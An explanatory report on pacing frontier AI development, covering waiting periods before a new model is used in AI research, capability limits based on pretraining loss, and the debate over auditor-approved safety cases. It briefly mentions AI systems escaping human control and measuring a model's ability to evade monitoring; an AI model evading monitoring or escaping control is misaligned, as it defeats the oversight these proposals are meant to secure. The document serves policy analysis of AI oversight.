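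The most important assumption may be how quickly AI acquires research taste, the judgement to choose good experiments and interpret them well. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the model that splits this judgement into two skills. One is predicting whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large one, which an AI system can practise because the large experiment gives a clear answer. The other is recognising whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If this second skill improves at a sixth of the speed the AI Futures Project assumes, the forecast for AI that outperforms top experts moves from June 2027 to February 2029.

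That shift of 20 months is about five times the delay from a 60-day wait, so forecasts of when a waiting rule would run out of time are very uncertain. Estimates of the delay's length may be more reliable, because in the formula the delay depends on how much the acceleration factor rises, not on how long the rise takes.

A long pause can delay dangerous capabilities less than a short one if research continues during it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is delaying its next model by six weeks and moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", but Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more. A 14-day wait for every new model would postpone them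 more, because it slows the research itself.

### What a short wait does for a safety argument

A two-month wait lengthens a validity period only a little. In the earlier example, where the pace doubles every year, the inability argument lasts 11 months, and by then the pace is 1.9 times its starting level. If AI assistance causes all of that increase, then by the formula above a 60-day wait adds 38 days and a 14-day wait adds 9.

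Waiting periods are useful even if they delay superintelligence by only four months, because the order of events matters more than the extra time. A 60-day wait lets evaluators finish their tests and have others review them before the model writes code and training data for its successor. Without the wait, they may discover a dangerous ability only after the model has done that work. If the model is closer to a threshold than expected, the developer can shorten the validity period of its next argument, or prepare other protections, before the model speeds up research any further.

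A waiting period works better for some dangers than for others. Evaluators can test a model's skill at cyberattacks without giving it to the company's researchers, but the best evidence of labour uplift, meaning how much a model speeds up research, comes from researchers who use it. To measure uplift during the wait, a developer would need to run small controlled trials, and a rule such as annawang's would have to count them as safety testing.

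A waiting period also lets staff use the model once the time is up, whatever the tests showed, unless another rule stops them. Amodei's principles would let the government block internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. annawang mentions another option, a wait that lasts until the developer meets some condition. A rule could combine a fixed wait with such a condition, keeping the model out of research until at least 60 days have passed and reviewers have accepted the argument for its safety. The fixed minimum would remove the incentive to rush the tests.

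### Limits on pretraining loss

A capability limit goes further than a waiting period because it stops progress at a set level until people are ready to go past it. If such a limit held, an inability argument would stay valid no matter how fast research became. However, it is hard to find a capability measure that rises whenever the danger does.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss in November 2026. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. For a text of N tokens, where the model gave each token that actually came next a probability p,

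loss = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p)

A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities, so its loss is lower. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal for AI companies to each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

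Loss has some advantages over benchmarks because it doesn't depend on a stock of hard tasks that models eventually solve, and developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It also reflects gains from better algorithms, which a limit on compute misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who makes this point and notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

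Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve and three objections. The most serious objection is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher, about a year's progress at Anthropic's old pace.

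OpenAI's figures support this objection. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after the pretraining stage and the move to reasoning models. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

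Kaplan also objects that a developer can change a model's loss through the way it trains the model or formats the test. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want the official figure to stay high. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero. Even if nobody cheats, different companies' figures are hard to compare because each company measures loss with its own code and data.

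The last objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to combine several measures instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on loss would still allow, using 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, the models gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models with published weights gained 13.3 points a year overall. A limit could therefore slow progress to about 52% of its previous pace (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

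In the earlier example, where the horizon doubles every two months and the argument lasts 8 months, progress at 52% of the pace would extend the argument to about 15 months, with a range of 11 to 23 months across the interval. Ivanov concedes that the result may not apply to the most advanced models, especially if a limit made companies put all their effort into later training. So a limit on loss could help slow progress, but a developer cannot base an inability argument on it, because a model can stay within the limit and still cross the capability threshold.

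### The dispute over pacing by safety case

Another way to set a limit is to let auditors decide case by case. To deploy a model, a company would have to argue that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If third-party auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had answered their concerns. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that this approach would act too late and would probably not stop dangerous models.

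Westover compares planning to stop later to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is can misjudge how well the brakes work. Some dangers also arise before deployment. Thieves could steal the algorithms for a dangerous model from a company with poor security, even if the company never builds the model. And a promise to stop later is less convincing to other companies and countries than a costly slowdown now, which makes it harder to agree on a common pause.

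The other main objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without settled principles, while companies and governments pressed them to let progress continue. Westover expects companies to keep taking the same risks, "but now with a stamp of approval".

The best reply to the cliff analogy is that auditors can require a braking distance. The margin set out earlier already includes the time a developer needs to respond, so auditors could refuse a model that was still several doublings below the threshold. But stopping early has a drawback if rivals continue. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) makes this argument against companies that stop unilaterally. It says that if no global pause is possible, the leading companies can stop without falling behind only while their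 lead over less careful rivals lasts, and that they should save that time for the last moment, when AI systems close to superintelligence can help with alignment research. A company that used up a six-month lead today would have weaker AI assistants for that research.

Defenders can say that a lack of evidence should count against the developer. If nobody can show that a dangerous model is safe, an honest auditor has to refuse it, and development stops. For a model well below the threshold, the developer needs only an inability argument, not a theory of alignment.

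This reply works for weak models but is much less convincing near the threshold. A company can stop at the last moment only if it knows when that moment has come, and Anthropic told investors that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration in time. Alexander also calls the plan dangerous and recommends it only as a fallback. Auditors could demand a margin of several doublings, but current models may already fall within that margin, and rejecting them would mean halting development now. Westover doubts that auditors would do this under pressure, which seems reasonable.

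A waiting period avoids much of the problem, because an auditor can check a date even when experts disagree about the risk. Westover proposes a six-month lag as a stopgap, or else a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a cap on the compute that companies use for it. The longer such rules delay American companies, the more of the American lead over China they could use up. Westover puts that lead at several months, and a 60-day wait that only American companies observed could use up about four of them. The real loss would probably be smaller, since much of China's progress builds on American work and would slow too.
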